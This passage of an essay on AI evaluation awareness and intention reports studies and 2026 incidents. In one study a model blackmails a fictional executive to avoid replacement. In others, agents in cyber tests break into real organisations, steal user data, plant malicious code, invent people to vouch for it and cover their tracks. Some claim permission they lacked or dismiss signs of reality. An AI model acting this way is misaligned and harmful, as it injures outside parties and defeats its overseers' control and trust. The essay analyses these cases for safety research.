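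A model that threatens an invented person it mistakes for a real one is in much the same position as Pyare Shivpuri, who thought he was handling drugs when the substance was vegetable matter. A model that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise makes the opposite error, like the player who insults a real woman because he thinks she is software. A model may also act without assessing whether the outcome is real.

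### Threatening an executive who doesn't exist

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, the model handles email for an invented company. It reads that Kyle, an executive, plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. The researchers wrote the story so that blackmail seemed the only way to stop him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86% of samples, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans.

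The researchers then told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and that it should first consider which. It called the situation real in 21.4% of 500 samples, called it an evaluation in 64.8%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the samples in which it called the situation real (about 59 of 107), but in only 6.5% of those in which it called it an evaluation (about 21 of 324). Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference.

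But the model's own judgement determined which group each sample fell into. In some samples, a focus on the danger of being replaced may have led the model both to call the situation real and to threaten Kyle. The judgement would then accompany the blackmail without causing it. Anthropic also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

### Telling a model that it is being tested

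Researchers can better test whether the judgement matters by changing it. They sometimes use a *model organism*, a model trained to have a trait so that they can study it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one that had learned to produce a particular marker in its output. The marker appeared more often when researchers added a sentence to the model's instructions telling it that it was in an evaluation, and almost disappeared when they told it that it was not. Directly altering the model's internal activity worked less well than telling it.

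The researchers had trained the model to respond this way, so the result shows that such a judgement can control behaviour, but not how much it does so in other models.

Telling the model that it was in real use had a much weaker effect than telling it that it was not in an evaluation. The researchers point out that developers can evaluate a model while people are using it, so real use does not rule out evaluation. An agent's actions can have real effects even when it is being tested. A driving test takes place on a real road, and a learner who knows she is being tested can still run someone over.

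### What a model's statement shows

Researchers often look for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by counting how often it mentions a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, separates these unprompted remarks from a model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked. According to the paper, a model could reasonably suspect a test from its task alone, because many of the dangers evaluators look for arise only in jobs that models probably don't yet do.

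A model can say it is being tested when it isn't. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate of such remarks from its model with the normal rate on prompts from real use, which would be zero if models made these remarks only during tests. The report also warns that a model's silence is no evidence that it is unaware. For its own audits, Anthropic chose its main examples from runs in which the model hadn't mentioned an evaluation, but it also says this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

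*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this caution. A model's internal activity may distinguish tests from real use even though the model rarely mentions the difference. Altering that activity changed how often several models mentioned being tested, though the effect was much weaker in the larger models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that evaluation awareness is probably several partly related phenomena, and that nobody can yet reliably infer what a model will say or do from what it represents.

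If a model writes "this is a test", the idea of a test has at least entered its reasoning and may influence what comes next. The sentence doesn't show that the idea changed what the model did. It may even be an excuse for something the model was going to do anyway, a possibility that became important in the summer of 2026.

### Real companies in a supposed exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports, from a review of 141,006 test runs, that three models broke into the systems of real organisations. Their task was to get into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

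In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developers want. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements. It also reported a fourth incident, from January, which it has studied less closely.

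The investigators paused copies of the runs to ask the models questions. They also replayed the runs from chosen points, editing the evidence to see whether the models would act differently. They found that the three models had different beliefs about what their surroundings were.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account. It wrote that the website was real, and when the investigators asked, it said so in 89% of its answers. But in 75% of its answers it also said that it had permission, apparently because it assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, the model kept engaging with the site almost as often after further proof that the company was real (67%) as before (69%). A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, most of which was just reading, and an explicit note from the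 operator stopped it altogether.

The second model, an unreleased Anthropic research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It decided it was in a sealed copy of the whole internet and broke into outsiders' systems. Later it recognised a real company's name and stopped. This may have been luck, since in replays from the same point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when the investigators replaced the name with an invented one. It always stopped when they wrote into its reasoning that the setting was real, and never when they wrote that it was simulated. What is written in a model's reasoning can therefore change what it does next, whether or not it reflects what the model already believed.

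Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software into a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided that the internet was simulated and interpreted later signs of reality as clever details of the simulation. When investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the run.

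In replays from the point where Mythos 5 settled on its plan, it said that its target might be real in about 11% of cases, rising to 88% when the signs of reality were stronger. It went ahead equally often either way, in about 45% of cases. Only an outright statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its chosen route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

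Mythos 5 was also twice as likely to admit possible harm when the investigators told it that no operator would read its answer (27% against 13%). Tools for reading the model's internal activity showed some signs of unexpressed doubts, but Anthropic considers these inconclusive and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently, which matters because Anthropic was judging its own models.

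Stated beliefs can mislead software as well as people. Anthropic tested a monitoring program on the Mythos 5 run. The program flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when it could see only the actions and their results.

### A real person at the other end

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, covers the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had provided internet access on purpose. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

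In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a real software project. It invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and that its analysis so far gives "a mixed picture". According to passages from the institute's technical report quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), it is uncertain how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people, and the agent seems to have wrongly thought that the project was connected with its task.

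The cover-up suggests that the agent expected someone or something to react to what they found. It could have expected this whether it took the setting to be real or simulated, since a player in a spy game also hides things from other characters, including those that software controls. The cover-up therefore does not prove that the agent knew there were people to deceive.

### Worse behaviour in a supposed simulation

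Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it said its situation was real, but later models behaved worse when they said it was simulated. Anthropic built simulated versions of the 2026 incidents, in which the hidden information lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated. Mythos 5 took the whole setting to be simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it said the machines were real but dismissed anyone it met there as a bot or an actor.

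The two results may be compatible, because the supposed tests had different purposes. A model that suspects the blackmail story is a test has reason to think it is a test of honesty, which the model would pass by not blackmailing anyone. In the hacking exercise, the model's instructions were to break in, so it could pass by continuing to hack. If this is right, evaluators need to know both whether a model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is for.

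There are two reasons for caution about the simulated versions. An automated program was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. And when a model concluded that it was in a simulation, it was correct, so the conclusion is much less worrying there than it was on the real internet.

### Mistake, recklessness or intention

The models that broke into real systems certainly affected them, whatever the models took those systems to be. Someone like Rehak, who denies that AI systems have intentions, would describe the break-ins as a tool malfunctioning. If a model can have aims, whether it did harm *intentionally* depends on how its action is described, just as Davidson's man intentionally turned on the light but did not intentionally alert the prowler.

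Opus 4.7 intentionally attacked a company that it took to be real. Its mistake was about whether it had permission. A demolition crew tricked by a forged order knocks down a house intentionally, but doesn't intentionally go against the owner's wishes. Opus 4.7 hadn't been shown even a forged order, so it was more like a crew that starts work after seeing the right name on a gate. When the investigators asked who had permitted an attack on a real company, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

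The research model is the most plausible case of a mistake about the setting. It investigated whether the setting was real, and it stopped when it recognised a real company. But it did not weigh the evidence fairly. It judged that 31% of the evidence it gathered pointed to a real internet, while a separate copy that saw the same items one at a time judged that 66% did. Othello likewise killed Desdemona because of a mistaken belief that he was far too ready to accept.

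It is harder to say that Mythos 5 acted *because* of a mistake. If it had, correcting the mistake should have changed what it did. Telling the model outright that its target was real did change its behavior, but strong evidence did not, even when the model admitted that the target might be real. Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Momentum may explain some of it. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

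By Ward and colleagues' test for intention, Mythos 5 intended to enter the security company's database but didn't intend to affect the fifteen outside systems. The model published its software to reach a user at the fictional company. It would have had the same reason to do so if the fifteen systems had been going to install harmful software anyway, so it didn't intend to affect them, even if it foresaw that it might. It entered the database deliberately in pursuit of its task, but it didn't need the database to belong to a real company. Anthropic found five places in the run where the model remarked that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, although it wasn't considering anything harmful at those moments. An agent like this is dangerous even if it doesn't want to hurt anyone real, because its aim gives it no reason to care whether anyone is real.

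The agent in the institute's tests intended to deceive whoever was reviewing its code, because its plan depended on that deception. Whether it intended to deceive a *person* depends on what it believed the reviewer was, which nobody has established.

### Who is responsible

Much of the case against the developers and testers doesn't depend on what the models believed. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, the models' instructions contained a false statement about the internet and set no limits on where to search. The usual safeguards were off, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice. If an instructor hands a trainee live ammunition and says it is blank, the instructor is responsible for what happens, even if it was an honest mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the supply of evaluations,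 not as four separate failures by models.

AISI connected its agents to the internet without forbidding them to target real people, and it never told them they were offline. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. The institute says it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. Willison is not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

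One could reply that the trainee should have noticed the bullets were real. The faulty set-up doesn't fully explain what happened, because other models did better with the same evidence. When the investigators replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan, Mythos 5 held back on its next turn about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time.

But this reply shifts responsibility from the people who built the test to the people who trained the model, and Anthropic both trained these models and chose to run them without safeguards. Anthropic has looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in the model's training and found no single root cause. That may excuse the company for not removing the bias beforehand, but it doesn't excuse leaving the connection unchecked, because the purpose of testing a model before release is to find out what it will do.

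Holding the models themselves responsible would require more than showing that they acted intentionally. Responsible people can usually be expected to answer for what they did and to act on that answer later. The research model admitted its bias when questioned, and Opus 4.7 admitted that it had overstepped. But Opus 4.7 had claimed to be authorised one question earlier, and the investigators found that the wording of their questions affected the models' answers. These admissions are useful evidence about how the models respond to correction, but the organisations whose systems they entered still need someone else to notify them and repair the damage.
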